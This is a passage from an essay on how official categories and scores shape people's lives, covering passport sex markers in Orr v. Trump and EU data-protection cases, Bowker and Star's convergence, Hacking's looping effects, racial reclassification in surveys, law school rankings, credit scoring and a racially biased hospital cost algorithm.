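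The plaintiffs say that the policy is arbitrary, violates their rights to travel, privacy and equal protection, and forces them to express something about themselves that they reject. One plaintiff, Reid Solomon-Lane, is a married father of three who transitioned 18 years earlier. He says on the ACLU's page about the case, *Orr v. Trump*, that a passport marked with the sex he was assigned at birth would out him whenever he used it.

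His objection exposes a weakness in the comparison with country of birth. An official cannot see where a traveller was born, but may well compare an M or F with the person at the desk. An accurate record of sex at birth can then make the official doubt that the passport belongs to its holder. The government could answer that officials can check identity from the photograph, but then it is less clear why the passport needs a sex marker, apart from ICAO's requirement.

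The three dissenting justices argued that the matter was not urgent, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Orr v. Trump*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson saw no immediate harm to the government in waiting for a full decision, because transgender Americans had been able to change their passport sex markers for 33 years. Gay City News' *Federal appeals court refuses to stay injunction against Trump administration passport policy* reported that Judge Kobick and a judge in a separate Maryland case had both thought the equal protection claim would probably succeed.

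No court has yet given a final judgment on the policy in the Massachusetts case. By 2026 the plaintiffs wanted to drop the injunction, which no longer protected them, so that the trial court could resume work. In *Orr v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit cancelled the injunction on 5 June and dismissed the appeal as moot, without deciding whether the policy is lawful. The two sides are now exchanging evidence, which the ACLU expects to last until at least spring 2027.

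### What "accurate" meant in *Deldits*

European judges have considered the accuracy of such records under data protection law. *Deldits* concerned VP, an Iranian to whom Hungary granted refugee status in 2014 because of his transgender identity. The authorities relied on medical certificates he had supplied, which stated that he was born female and had a male gender identity, but they entered him in the asylum register as female. When he asked for a correction in 2022, they refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery.

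The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 13 March 2025, two months after its decision on French railway titles. Under the GDPR, people have a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), whether data are accurate depends on the purpose for which an authority collected them. If Hungary recorded gender to identify refugees, the entry would appear to refer to the gender in which VP lived, and "female" would be wrong. The Court left the Hungarian judges to establish the purpose.

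The court ruled that Hungary could not use its lack of a procedure for legally recognising a change of gender to limit the right to correction. An authority may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but never for proof of surgery. The judgment does not make every person's own statement conclusive or require every register to record gender identity.

Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, relied on that last limit in a later case. A trans woman asked to correct her entry in the national register of personal data and addresses, which listed her as male. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, reports that the Kúria refused because this register copies its entry from the birth registry, which records sex at birth, so the entry was accurate regardless of how she lived now. The Kúria considered *Deldits* different because the asylum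 register was an original source of identity data.

Szabó, a Hungarian lawyer who advised the woman's side, calls this a misreading of EU law. He points out that the column in the second register is labelled "sex", without "at birth", and that officials use it to identify people today. His account is partisan, and the decision had not been published when he wrote it, but his objection is a good one. If a register's purpose is only to repeat another register, a faithful copy can never be inaccurate, however officials use it. The purpose test protects people only if judges look at how an authority uses its data as well as where the data came from.

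On 12 March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the case of a Bulgarian trans woman living in Italy. Bulgaria did not allow any change to her recorded sex. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-43/24* (2026) requires member states to allow such changes for citizens who have used their right to move to another EU country. When people's documents do not match the gender in which they live, they can be forced to dispel doubts about their identity at borders and at work. Because the court's reasoning depends on free movement, the ruling does not directly help Bulgarians who have never left the country.

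Her case also shows that changing only the sex entry may not be enough, because other entries would still disclose the old value. EAPIL's *CJEU* (2026) explains that the ruling also covers first name, patronymic, family name and personal identification number.

### Three meanings in one column

The parties in these cases disagree partly because a column headed "sex" or "gender" can hold at least three different facts:

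| Meaning | What the entry records | When the entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sex at birth | What somebody observed and registered at the birth | That person made a mistake |
| Legal status | The sex that the law assigns to someone for a given purpose, such as a pension | It differs from the current legal position |
| Gender identity | The gender the person identifies with, and often lives in | It differs from what the person would truthfully report |

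For most people all three agree, so one column serves every purpose and nobody has to decide which of the three it records. When a trans person asks for a correction, someone has to decide. The American government and the plaintiffs in *Orr* both want accurate passports, but the government wants passports to record what is in the first row, and the plaintiffs want them to record what is in the third.

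Even if each of the three facts could only be M or F, there would be eight possible combinations. Someone who reads an F can rule out four of them if they know it records sex at birth, but only one, the combination in which all three are M, if they don't know which fact it records. People whose gender identity is neither M nor F add more combinations, which the column cannot represent.

When one column serves all three purposes, a correction for one purpose can introduce an error for another. British officials in the 1950s could change people's legal status only by rewriting the record of their sex at birth. Ferguson's new entry gave him the right wage, but it would mislead historians or doctors who took it as a record of what somebody had observed at his birth. The Hungarian register has the opposite problem. It preserves the sex recorded at birth, which officials then use to identify an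 adult who lives as a woman.

When a definition changes, entries made under the old and new definitions can also remain in the same records. An agency that counts the F markers on American passports will count both markers that holders chose themselves and markers that the State Department matched to sex at birth. The total fits neither definition, and the agency cannot separate the two groups without going back to the applications.

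Szabó suggests keeping sex at birth in the birth registry and current sex or gender in the register that officials use for identification. Each entry could then be accurate for its own purpose, and a hospital or pension office could ask for the one it needs. A doctor might still need information that neither entry provides, such as which organs a patient has now. Separate records also put privacy at risk, because anyone with access to both could quickly list every person whose entries differ. British officials in the 1960s had to compile such a list by hand.

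## How using a category can make it true

When a record does not match someone's life, officials can correct the record, as many trans people have asked them to do. The record can also stay the same while the person, or everyone around them, changes to match it, which Bowker and Star call convergence. This is the strongest version of the claim that measurement creates categories, and people easily confuse it with three weaker ones.

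### Four meanings of "create"

| What classification may create | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| A record | Outside developers receive "female" for a Facebook user who wrote "agender" | The entry itself |
| A legal or administrative status | Jonathan Ferguson's amended birth registration moves him to the men's pay scale | A rule that attaches rights or duties to the category |
| A change in how people act or see themselves | Someone begins to talk and dress as they think members of the category do | A comparison of the same people before and after, or with similar people whom nobody classified |
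| A world that fits the description | Vandals wreck a house because a sign says it is condemned | Evidence that the description fitted less well before people acted on it |

Classification creates records by definition, so saying that it does tells us little. The claim that it creates statuses is also fairly safe, since nobody could be "Coloured" under South Africa's Population Registration Act before parliament passed it. But a new status need not change how people see themselves. David Wong could hold a white identity card in Durban without thinking of himself as a white man.

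A category can change people's behaviour without producing convergence, because people can react against it. Someone recorded as a woman on a form may become more determined to tell others that they are not one. The form has then affected them, but its description fits them less well than before.

### Convergence and the schizophrenia example

Bowker and Star explain convergence with an imagined case in which an official classification treats every disease as purely physical. Hospitals then set up their tests and forms to record only physical signs, and they offer only physical treatments. Under these conditions, schizophrenia can only result from a chemical imbalance in the brain, and it becomes "impossible to think or act otherwise".

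This example combines a change in hospital practice with a change in what causes the illness. Hospital practice would come to match the classification, because staff would look for physical signs and treat what they found. But if violence at home contributed to some cases, it would still do so whether or not the form had a line for it, and the hospitals would have lost a way of finding out. As pragmatists, Bowker and Star might reject this distinction, but patients have a practical reason to keep it, because a drug may fail them for a reason that nobody recorded.

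Other examples in the book fit the word better. A director whose film has received an X rating has a strong incentive to make it really X-rated. People feel free to trash a house once the authorities have put up a notice condemning it. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton called this pattern a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his best-known example, a sound bank fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money.

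People can also come to fit a description of them. Bowker and Star mention Londoners from the East End who learn how to be cockney from *EastEnders*, a television soap opera about people like them. They also imagine an Anglo-Australian whose official documents allow only one of those identities. If friends also press the person to choose, because it makes small talk easier, the person is likely to become increasingly Australian and to take Australia's cricket losses personally. Both examples are plausible, but Bowker and Star cite no study that followed such people over time.

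### The argument in steps

Bowker and Star do not present their argument as a list of premises, but the reasoning seems to run as follows:

1. Institutions act on records.
2. Records admit only the values on a list.
3. When institutions act on records, they give some people money, care or attention and withhold it from others.
4. People and organisations adapt in order to get what they need.
5. The world therefore moves towards the record.

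Bowker and Star's example of a catalogue of nurses' work shows how using a category might make it true. Hospitals traditionally included nursing in the price of a room, and one nurse protested, "I am not a bed!" Researchers at the University of Iowa listed 336 nursing tasks, such as "cough enhancement", partly so that hospitals could see what nurses did and work out what it cost. If a hospital uses the list to decide how many nurses it needs, its nurses have a reason to spend more time on listed tasks and less on anything else. Managers might also give the supposedly unskilled tasks to other staff. Nursing would then look more like a collection of separate tasks than it did before the list existed. Bowker and Star describe this as a danger that the Iowa researchers knew about, not as something they observed.

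Each premise has exceptions. Institutions do not always act on what is written down. The criminal law of early nineteenth-century England prescribed death for crimes as small as stealing a loaf of bread, but few juries would impose it. According to Bowker and Star, executions became much rarer even as the law grew harsher. A more ordinary exception is a database column that no program reads.

The list of permitted values also controls the data less than it seems to, because people can use the same values differently. Bowker and Star imagine two clerks entering data into a medical database. One regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out, while the other considers it a routine procedure and includes it. Someone who later compiles statistics from the database may never notice the difference. If the entries do not describe the world consistently, it is hard to say which description the world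 is supposed to come to match.

Institutions can make an accurate description false by distributing money or care because of it. A doctor records tuberculosis so that the patient can be treated, and if the treatment works, the patient no longer has the disease. Governments count poor households partly to reduce their number. The third premise can therefore be true while the conclusion is false.

Finally, people can change their paperwork without changing what they do. American insurers pay for psychoanalysis only if the analyst reports a diagnosis from the DSM, the official manual of mental disorders, although its biomedical approach conflicts with psychoanalytic theory. An academic friend of Bowker and Star used to choose her diagnosis together with her analyst. They wanted one that would sound serious enough to the insurer but wouldn't harm her if it leaked, and settled on obsessive-compulsive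 because they reasoned that no university would penalise a professor for it. Nothing in the story suggests that the diagnosis changed her therapy. But psychoanalysts have begun to use the manual's terms as shorthand among themselves, so the paperwork may eventually affect how they practise.

A match between the record and the world does not prove convergence, because the record may have been accurate from the start. Most people who select "Female" on a sign-up page, for example, were already women. Convergence is most likely where an institution controls something people need, rewards them for fitting the category, and can tell whether they have changed anything beyond their paperwork.

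### When convergence breaks down

Bowker and Star themselves see limits to how far using a category can make it true. They accept the sociologist Bruno Latour's definition of reality as "that which resists", and argue that too many people and things take part in any system for it to stay fixed forever. Convergence can also break down over time or when a category crosses a border.

Bowker and Star's example is hysteria. At the end of the nineteenth century, doctors, social theorists and novelists used the diagnosis to discuss pain, anxiety and arguably the changing position of women. When it went out of medical fashion, doctors divided the people who would once have received it among many unrelated diagnoses. These patients no longer had a reason to see the same doctors, and they could not learn from one another what hysteria was. Their symptoms may have continued, but the clinics and shared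 expectations that sustained the category had gone. The new records also could not be traced continuously back to the old diagnosis, so a historian cannot simply count hysterics before and after.

### Hacking's looping effects and Cooper's objection

If patients learn from a diagnosis how to be ill, doctors who study those patients may revise the diagnosis. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality. Psychiatrists in the United States began to diagnose it more often in the 1970s, at first in patients who had two or three personalities. Within about a decade, by Hacking's account, the average number of personalities per patient was 17. Doctors took the higher number as part of the disorder, and new patients then encountered the revised description.

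In convergence, the world changes to fit a fixed description. In looping, the description changes along with the people it describes, so the two may never settle into a match.

Hacking was also wary of the phrase "social construction", which is often used for such processes. *The Social Construction of What?* (Hacking, 1999) says that any such claim starts from the idea that the thing in question was not inevitable. Many writers add that it is bad and that people would be better off without it, but each of these claims needs its own argument. Something that depends on society can also be hard to escape. Hacking describes anorexia as at least partly a social construction, since it flourishes only in some places and periods, but adds that this does not help the young women who suffer from it. Similarly, a critic can show that Facebook could have offered more than two genders in 2004 without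 showing that the two options changed anyone.

In *Why Hacking is Wrong about Human Kinds*, the philosopher Rachel Cooper (2004) disputed Hacking's conclusion that the feedback he called looping makes kinds of people, such as child abusers or the unemployed, radically unlike natural kinds such as gold or tigers. She argued that a kind can change under human influence and still be a natural kind. Farmers who sort cattle into good and bad milkers, and breed only from the good ones, also change what they classify. People may change because they know their label, which cows do not, but Hacking would need a further argument to show that this difference makes kinds of people any less natural.

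Cooper's objection is compatible with looping. It rejects only the inference that, because people respond to a category, the category does not belong to nature. Looping also needs evidence in each case. Diagnoses of multiple personality, for example, could have increased partly because psychiatrists looked harder for it. The order of events matters too. LGBT organisations helped to draw up Facebook's longer list of genders, so at that point people were influencing the software. It would take separate evidence to show that the list then led other users to describe themselves differently.

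### Race in an American survey

*Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) examines changes in recorded race, using a survey that followed 12,686 Americans aged 14 to 22 in 1979. Interviewers returned every year, and later every two years. In almost every round up to 1998, the interviewer finished by recording the person's race as "black", "white" or "other", without special instructions and after hearing about the person's work, income and family.

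Interviewers recorded a different race from the one in the previous survey in 6% of cases, and 20% of the people had at least one such change. Interviewers also recorded gender at the end of the survey, but that entry changed in only 0.27% of cases.

Saperstein and Penner then asked whether the changes followed events in people's lives. They compared people who had the same recorded race in the previous survey, and adjusted for characteristics such as age, region and the interviewer's race. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

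| The person had at some time | Odds of "white" | Odds of "black" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Been in prison or jail when interviewed | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Had a family income below the poverty line | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Been unemployed for more than four months in a year | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Received welfare | 0.88 | 1.19 |

The changes in probability are smaller than these ratios suggest. For example, a married 29-year-old father whom the last interviewer recorded as white has a predicted 96% chance of being recorded as white again, or odds of 24 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.71 for a prison term gives about 17 to 1, or a 94.5% chance. If he is also unmarried, poor and has been unemployed for a long time, the predicted chance falls to 85%.

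Saperstein and Penner attribute this to stereotypes. If interviewers associate prison and poverty with black people, they will more often see a poor former prisoner as black. They would then tend to record successful people as white and unsuccessful people as black, so part of the gap between the races in the data would come from how interviewers classified people. The data would fit the description "white people are better off" more closely, although nobody's income had changed.

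The same survey also asked people to identify themselves. In 1979 they chose from a card with 28 origins, and in 2002 they answered questions about race and Hispanic origin. Among the 7,710 people who answered both times, those who had gone through long unemployment had about twice the odds of identifying as black in 2002, after adjustment for their earlier answer. This comes closer to showing a change in how people see themselves, but people can change their answers for other reasons. For example, *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States* cites research in which 12% of adolescents reported one racial identity at home and another at school.

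### Could the changes be errors?

Two groups of critics replied in 2016. One group, Richard Alba, Noura Insolera and Scarlett Lindeman, argued that changes in racial classification are rare among non-Hispanic black and white Americans and occur mostly among Hispanic and mixed-race people, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Former Visiting Scholars Saperstein and Alba in American Journal of Sociology*.

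The survey's figures support them. In *Still Searching for a True Race?*, a reply to both groups, Saperstein and Penner (2016) report that interviewers classified 87% of the people who gave a Hispanic origin in 1979 inconsistently at least once, but only 8% of the others. The interviewers had no "Hispanic" box and had to choose between "white", "black" and "other". Of the people they recorded as "other" in one survey, 45% were recorded as "white" in the next. Only about 12% of all changes were between "black" and "white", with 554 in one direction and 553 in the other. Much of the movement therefore involved "other", the catch-all category on a short list.

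Kramer, DeFina and Hannon made a different objection, that random errors in recording race could produce the same pattern. An invented example shows how. Suppose that interviewers recorded 10,000 people as white last year, including 100 black people by mistake. Suppose also that 2% of the white people and 8% of the black people have been in prison. This year the interviewers make no mistakes:

| | Recorded as white last year | Recorded as black this year | Share that "changed" |
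|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has been in prison | 206 | 8 | 3.9% |
| Has not been in prison | 9,794 | 92 | 0.9% |

Former prisoners seem four times as likely to be reclassified as black because a larger share of them had their race recorded wrongly the year before, not because prison changed how anyone was classified. Kramer and colleagues tested this explanation on data in which people reported their own race. They gave everyone the same race in both years, changed 1.6% of the earlier entries at random, and still found effects about as large as those Saperstein and Penner had reported.

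Saperstein and Penner objected that real errors would affect the later answers as well as the earlier ones, so they repeated the simulation 1,000 times with errors in both. For people's own answers, error alone seldom matched the real results. Only 2% of the runs produced as large an effect of unemployment on identifying as black. But 43% of the runs produced as large an effect of prison on whether interviewers recorded someone as black, so random error could easily explain that result.

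A stricter test compares each person only with themselves at other times, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as ancestry. In Saperstein and Penner's reply, interviewers were 4.3 percentage points less likely to record people who had been in prison as "white" before this adjustment. Afterwards the gap was only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. In people's own answers, the gap fell from 8.7 points to 4.7 and remained statistically significant. Hannon and DeFina (2015), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, had already re-examined an earlier study of prison by Saperstein and Penner and found that being interviewed in prison or jail did not make people more likely to be recorded as "black".

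An experiment gives better evidence that social status can affect what an observer sees. Freeman and colleagues (2011), including Saperstein and Penner, showed people the same faces above either a business suit or a janitor's coveralls and asked them to click on a race. The clothes affected the answers, and even when people clicked "white" for a face above coveralls, they moved the mouse closer to "black" on the way.

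This research supports the claim that stereotypes can help create records, though the effect in the survey is small and uncertain. The changes in people's own answers give some support to the claim about how people see themselves. Neither result tests convergence. In the survey, events in people's lives came before a change of category, whereas in Bowker and Star's argument the category changes people's lives. An interviewer's note in a research file could hardly do that, because no employer or court acted on it.

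### The making of "Hispanic"

In *Making Hispanics* (2014), the sociologist G. Cristina Mora used archives and interviews to trace how Mexican Americans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans came to share one category in the United States. In the 1960s the three groups mostly lived in different regions and had separate organisations. Mexican American activists complained that the census counted their communities as white, which hid their poverty from the agencies that might have helped.

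The Census Bureau consulted the activists, and in 1980 it asked every household about Hispanic origin for the first time. Spanish-language broadcasters encouraged their audience to take part, then used the results to sell advertisers a national Hispanic market. The National Council of La Raza, which had represented Mexican Americans, began to speak for Hispanics in general. Mora found that nobody defined "Hispanic" very precisely, and argues that this vagueness helped because officials, activists and broadcasters could each use the term for their own purposes.

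This history closely follows the steps of the convergence argument. The census created a record and an administrative category, agencies and companies acted on the figures, and organisations changed to fit the category. By the end, there were national Hispanic associations, audiences and markets. Mora's study supports all four claims to some extent, and it is strongest on what organisations did. It cannot isolate the effect of the census question, because activists wanted the category before the Bureau adopted it, broadcasters had their own commercial reasons to promote it, and many of the people it covered already shared a language.

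The category still does not fully fit the people it describes. The census treats "Hispanic" as an ethnicity and not a race, but *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* cites a Pew survey in which two-thirds of Latinos said being Hispanic was part of their racial identity. Who counts as Hispanic also varies from one question to the next. Saperstein and Penner report that the survey they used counted 1,437 people as Hispanic at its first household interview, in 1978, but only 467 of them also counted as Hispanic by their answers in both 1979 and 2002.

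Among people who reported a Hispanic origin in 1979, those who had received welfare had about 46% higher odds of still identifying as Hispanic in 2002 than those who had not. Saperstein and Penner point out that if successful people stop calling themselves Hispanic, their success counts towards the average for non-Hispanics. Hispanic Americans can then look poorer as a group in statistics even while many families are doing better.

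### Law schools and their rankings

The clearest evidence of convergence comes from organisations that knew exactly how others were measuring them. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed administrators and professors at American law schools about what the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* had changed.

Many schools had moved money into whatever raised their position. They offered scholarships to applicants with high admission test scores, which counted in the formula, and sent brochures to the people who rated schools' reputations. Some put applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, whose students the magazine did not count at the time. Others gave their own graduates temporary jobs to improve the employment figures.

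Espeland and Sauder distinguish such gaming from self-fulfilling prophecy. A school that moves weak applicants to a part-time course improves its statistics without becoming a better school, which resembles the analyst's use of a convenient diagnosis. But a high rank also attracts stronger applicants, and raters who know little about a school may judge it partly by its previous rank. The ranking can then help make itself true, as a small and perhaps accidental difference between two schools grows into a real difference in students, money and reputation.

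The study supports the claim that measurement changes how people act, and gives good evidence of how convergence works. Interviews are less suited to showing how large the effect was, because administrators may blame the rankings for decisions they would have made anyway. There was also no similar group of unranked law schools for comparison.

Law schools also had unusually strong reasons to adapt. Their deans saw a new ranking every year, knew much of the formula, and could lose applicants if their school fell a few places. But a Facebook user whom the software reports to developers as "female" may never learn of it, and so can't adapt to it. In that case, the entry can change the user's life only through other people's decisions, such as which job advertisements to show them.

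## From categories to ranks

Sorting users into men and women on a sign-up form creates a ranking only if somebody uses the recorded gender to decide who gets more money, rights or standing.

### What turns a kind into a rank

The most direct way to rank categories is to make rules that entitle people in some categories to more than people in others. Such rules can rank categories without numerical scores, as when South African law reserved the best schools and neighbourhoods for white people and the British civil service paid men more than women.

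A score ranks people before anyone uses it. FICO credit scores in the United States run from 300 to 850, so a person with 700 ranks above a person with 650. But the ranking has no effect until somebody acts on it, usually by choosing a cut-off. The lender then divides people who differed only by degree into two groups and treats the groups differently.

Entitlements and cut-offs don't always leave lasting differences. If a cinema charges children under 16 half price, they all eventually turn 16 and pay full price, and the discount doesn't affect how fast they age. Differences can last and grow when people's treatment affects their next score.

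### One point apart

In an invented example, a lender charges 8% interest to anyone who scores 660 or more, charges 20% to anyone who scores from 600 to 659, and refuses everyone below 600. Nora scores 660 and Omar scores 659. Each borrows $10,000 for a year and can put aside $11,000 to repay it. Repaying in full adds 20 points to a score, and falling short takes off 60.

| | Nora | Omar |
|---|---:|---:|
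| Score at the start | 660 | 659 |
| Interest rate | 8% | 20% |
| Owes after a year | $10,800 | $12,000 |
| Can pay | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| New score | 680 | 599 |
| Second application | 8% again | Refused |

Their scores started one point apart and ended 81 points apart, although they borrowed the same amount and had the same means to repay it. Omar fell short because his interest rate was higher. At 8% he would have repaid the loan and reached a score of 679. But anyone who checks the lender's records will see that the borrower with the higher score repaid and the other did not, and may conclude that the score predicted repayment well.

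The outcome depends on both the cut-off and the effect of repayment on the score. If the interest rate instead rose by a tenth of a percentage point for each point below 660, Omar would pay 8.1%, owe $10,810, repay it and stay one point behind Nora. If the lender kept its cut-off but the score ignored repayment, Omar would still owe $1,200 more than Nora, but he could apply again with a score of 659 instead of 599.

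Real gaps can also close. Omar might find a cheaper lender or a better job, so the example shows that a tiny difference can grow, not that it usually does.

### Credit scores and life chances

The sociologist Max Weber defined a class as people whose life chances have a common cause, which is what they own or can sell in a market. Most later research on class looked at people's jobs. In *Classification Situations* (2013, reprinted 2017), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue that scoring systems now shape life chances in a similar way. They define a classification situation as a position in the credit market that affects a person's life chances and brings its own experience of debt. They extend the idea to other markets and compare their approach to Bowker and Star's, because both pairs study how institutions sort people into new categories.

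Fourcade and Healy distinguish classifications that decide who may enter a market from those that rank people inside it. American banks once practised redlining, refusing to lend in whole neighbourhoods, usually because of the residents' race. Loan officers also judged applicants by their appearance, their conversation and local gossip. In the 1970s the government endorsed credit scoring as a fairer method, and a 1974 law banned lenders from discriminating by race, religion or marital status.

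More people did enter the financial system. Between 1989 and 2007, the share of American households with a bank account suitable for everyday payments rose from 85% to 92%, and in the poorest fifth from 56% to 75%. But more people in almost every social group reported difficulty getting ordinary credit. Many turned to payday lenders, which advance money against a borrower's next wages and require a bank account. These lenders grew from about 2,000 shops in 1996 to 23,600 in 2007. They typically charged more than 400% a year, or about a third of the loan every month.

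Lenders compete for people with high credit scores, who can borrow cheaply to buy assets and become richer. These people are also better able to maintain their scores. In a 2009 survey, 56% of people with incomes above $75,000 had obtained their credit report, compared with 18% of those with incomes below $25,000. Law school deans could adapt to their rankings because they watched them closely, but many poorer borrowers do not watch their credit scores.

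Fourcade and Healy say that scores do more than preserve older inequalities. One of their reasons is that records of borrowing predict people's later outcomes far better than education or race does. This shows that the scores contain information that the older categories lack, but not that scoring causes the later differences. A score can predict well because it helped to cause the result, as it did for Omar. The research they cite on payday loans is more relevant, because economists found that using payday lenders led to more bankruptcies.

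The new positions also overlap with old groups. In interviews from 2010, Black users of payday loans tended to describe them as a necessary service, because banks had long turned them away. White users more often felt they had unfairly ended up in a system meant for other people, and spoke of "loans from hell". People in similar positions in the credit market therefore experienced it differently, depending on how lenders had treated their racial group in the past.

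A credit score affects more of a person's life when insurers, employers and landlords use it too. *Categories All the Way Down* (2017), a later article by Fourcade and Healy, argues that classification situations have greater consequences as markets share data and scoring methods. In the invented example, Omar's missed payment would matter much more if it also led a landlord to refuse him a flat.

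*Criminal Records as Classification Situations* applies the idea outside credit. It disputes the common view that a criminal record simply marks who is excluded, because people can now go through alternatives to ordinary prosecution or have their records cleared.

### *The Ordinal Society* and its critics

In *The Ordinal Society* (2024), Fourcade and Healy extend the argument from credit to digital life in general. Their main thesis, according to Bonnamy (*Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, The Ordinal Society*), is that constant measurement and ranking now structure economic and social life. They call a person's standing in the resulting data "eigencapital". Someone with a good record gets services and favourable treatment more easily from the automated systems that banks, insurers and governments use.

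Chorev (2025), in *Symposium on The Ordinal Society*, admires the book but finds it inconsistent. If the ordinal society is new, it should produce new kinds of inequality, yet much of the book describes how software reproduces or magnifies old ones. Chorev also doubts that organisations are moving towards a single ranking of everybody, because a credit card company and a university want to know different things. Fourcade and Healy reply that they never predicted a single ranking. They mean that many organisations now turn to scoring first, each with its own measures. For example, eight leading American colleges announced in spring 2025 that they would look for evidence of civility in applicants' online debates, which other participants score.

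Greta Krippner, another contributor to the symposium, points out that scores have not replaced categories everywhere. Car insurers advertise prices based on how each customer brakes and corners, but their pricing still depends largely on groups defined by gender, marital status and age. A gender field can therefore affect what a person pays even if the insurer has not scored that person individually.

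Fourcade and Healy answer that prices for groups and scores for individuals are two ways of presenting the same information. They show this in *Comment and Reply* (Brubaker, Fourcade and colleagues, 2025) with data on car accidents. Among women in rural areas not wearing seat belts, 973 accidents caused an injury and 3,246 did not, a ratio of 0.300. Among men in urban areas wearing seat belts, 380 did and 10,969 did not, a ratio of 0.035. An insurer could print a table with one ratio for each group, or use a formula that combines each driver's gender, location and seat-belt use into a personal score. With the same data and a suitable formula, both methods give the driver the same number.

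Gender can therefore help to rank people even when nobody has placed men above women as such. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, but people may not respond to them in the same way. Rural women could easily see that they all pay a high price and complain together, which would be harder for people who each know only their own score.

### Mortgage cut-offs in 2025

Rogers Brubaker, in the same exchange, objects to calling scores classifications. He argues that a classification needs classes, and a score only places people along a scale. Lenders do create classes when they choose a cut-off, but each lender chooses its own, so the classes exist only for that purpose and, unlike race or gender, don't follow people from one setting to another.

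Brubaker's example is Fannie Mae, a company that buys American home loans from lenders. In 2025 it used six minimum credit scores, from 620 to 720, for loans that a person rather than a computer program assesses. The minimum depends on factors such as whether the borrower is buying a home or taking cash out of one, their debt relative to their income, and whether the interest rate is fixed. Someone with a score of 690 could meet the minimum for one loan and miss it for another, and has little reason to identify with others who score 690.

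But the six minimums give different results only for people with scores from 620 to 719. Someone with 600 meets none of them, and someone with 740 meets them all. Different cut-offs can therefore produce fairly stable groups at the top and bottom. People at the bottom have fewer ways of buying a home even if they have no name for themselves and do not know of one another. Brubaker accepts that scoring contributes to lasting inequality, so the disagreement is mainly about whether "classification" is the right word for scoring.

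Most of this evidence comes from the United States. France and Germany have traditionally treated consumer loans as a danger, and American-style credit scores are much less common in countries with stronger welfare states. Juan Pablo Pardo-Guerra, the third critic in the symposium, asks whether middle-class people in Mexico or Brazil, who use many of the same apps as middle-class Americans, experience scoring in the same way.

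Research in South Africa suggests that the idea does apply elsewhere. Migozzi (2025), in *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?*, describes work there that began in 2015 as a study of house prices and segregation. Bankers and township estate agents kept bringing up credit scores, because bad ones shut people out of mortgages. Anyone who wants to buy or rent a home now faces a credit check, in a country that had made home ownership central to repairing the damage of apartheid.

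Migozzi calls the result a racialised form of sorting, but this short review of Fourcade and Healy's book gives no approval rates by race, so it does not show how closely credit scores follow the old racial ranks. Migozzi also criticises the book for focusing on the West and for never defining "digital capitalism", its name for the economy it describes.

### Patients ranked by their costs

Chorev's question about old and new inequality is difficult to answer for credit, because borrowers with different scores usually differ in many other ways. A study of American health care allows a better comparison. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that helps hospitals choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. Places are expensive,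 so hospitals want to give them to the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

The researchers worked with a large teaching hospital and had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider whether other patients above the 55th would benefit.

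The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, based on the previous year's insurance claims. The developers used cost as a proxy for need, so they did not have to measure illness. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, two patients with equal needs can have different costs if one has better access to care.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The averages for all patients suggest why:

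| Average per patient per year | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.31 | 4.94 |
| Emergency visits | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Cost of care | $8,442 | $7,540 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions but cost only 12% more. They also had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits, as one would expect if they had more trouble getting regular care. A system that ranks patients by cost will treat some of this missing care as a sign of better health.

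Of the patients selected for extra help, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would rise to 46.5% if Black and White patients with the same score were equally healthy.

An auditor could detect the bias only by also looking at how ill the patients were. Black patients made up about 12% of the people in the study but 17.7% of those selected, so an auditor who compared only these two figures might have concluded that the software favoured them.

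The researchers also tested a remedy. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, bias fell by 84% when the predictions no longer relied on cost alone. Changing what the software predicts greatly reduced the bias without first removing the inequality in access to care. However, the figure describes only the software's predictions, not how many hospitals adopted the change or whether their patients became healthier.

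### The same patients under two measures

A defender of scoring might say that scores only record inequality that already exists, so they aren't to blame for it. Black Americans had worse access to care long before anyone wrote this software, and the cost figures were presumably accurate.

We can test the objection by changing only the measure and keeping the patients, their illnesses and their medical histories the same. About 177 of every 1,000 patients selected are Black if the hospital ranks by predicted cost, and about 465 would be if it corrected for the difference in illness. The choice of measure alone therefore gives 288 of the 1,000 places to different people.

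The objection is still partly right, because the score did not make Black patients sicker and the gap in costs came from unequal treatment in the past. But the hospital chose to rank patients by cost, which carried that inequality over into a new benefit. Another measure would have carried over much less of it, so the score helped to produce a new inequality as well as reflecting an old one.

The comparison also depends on how well the researchers measured illness. They counted chronic conditions from diagnoses in the hospital's records, which may miss diseases in people who rarely see a doctor. If undiagnosed disease was more common among Black patients, the count would understate their needs too, and 46.5% might be too low. Obermeyer and colleagues reduced this risk by also checking laboratory results such as blood sugar, but these exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

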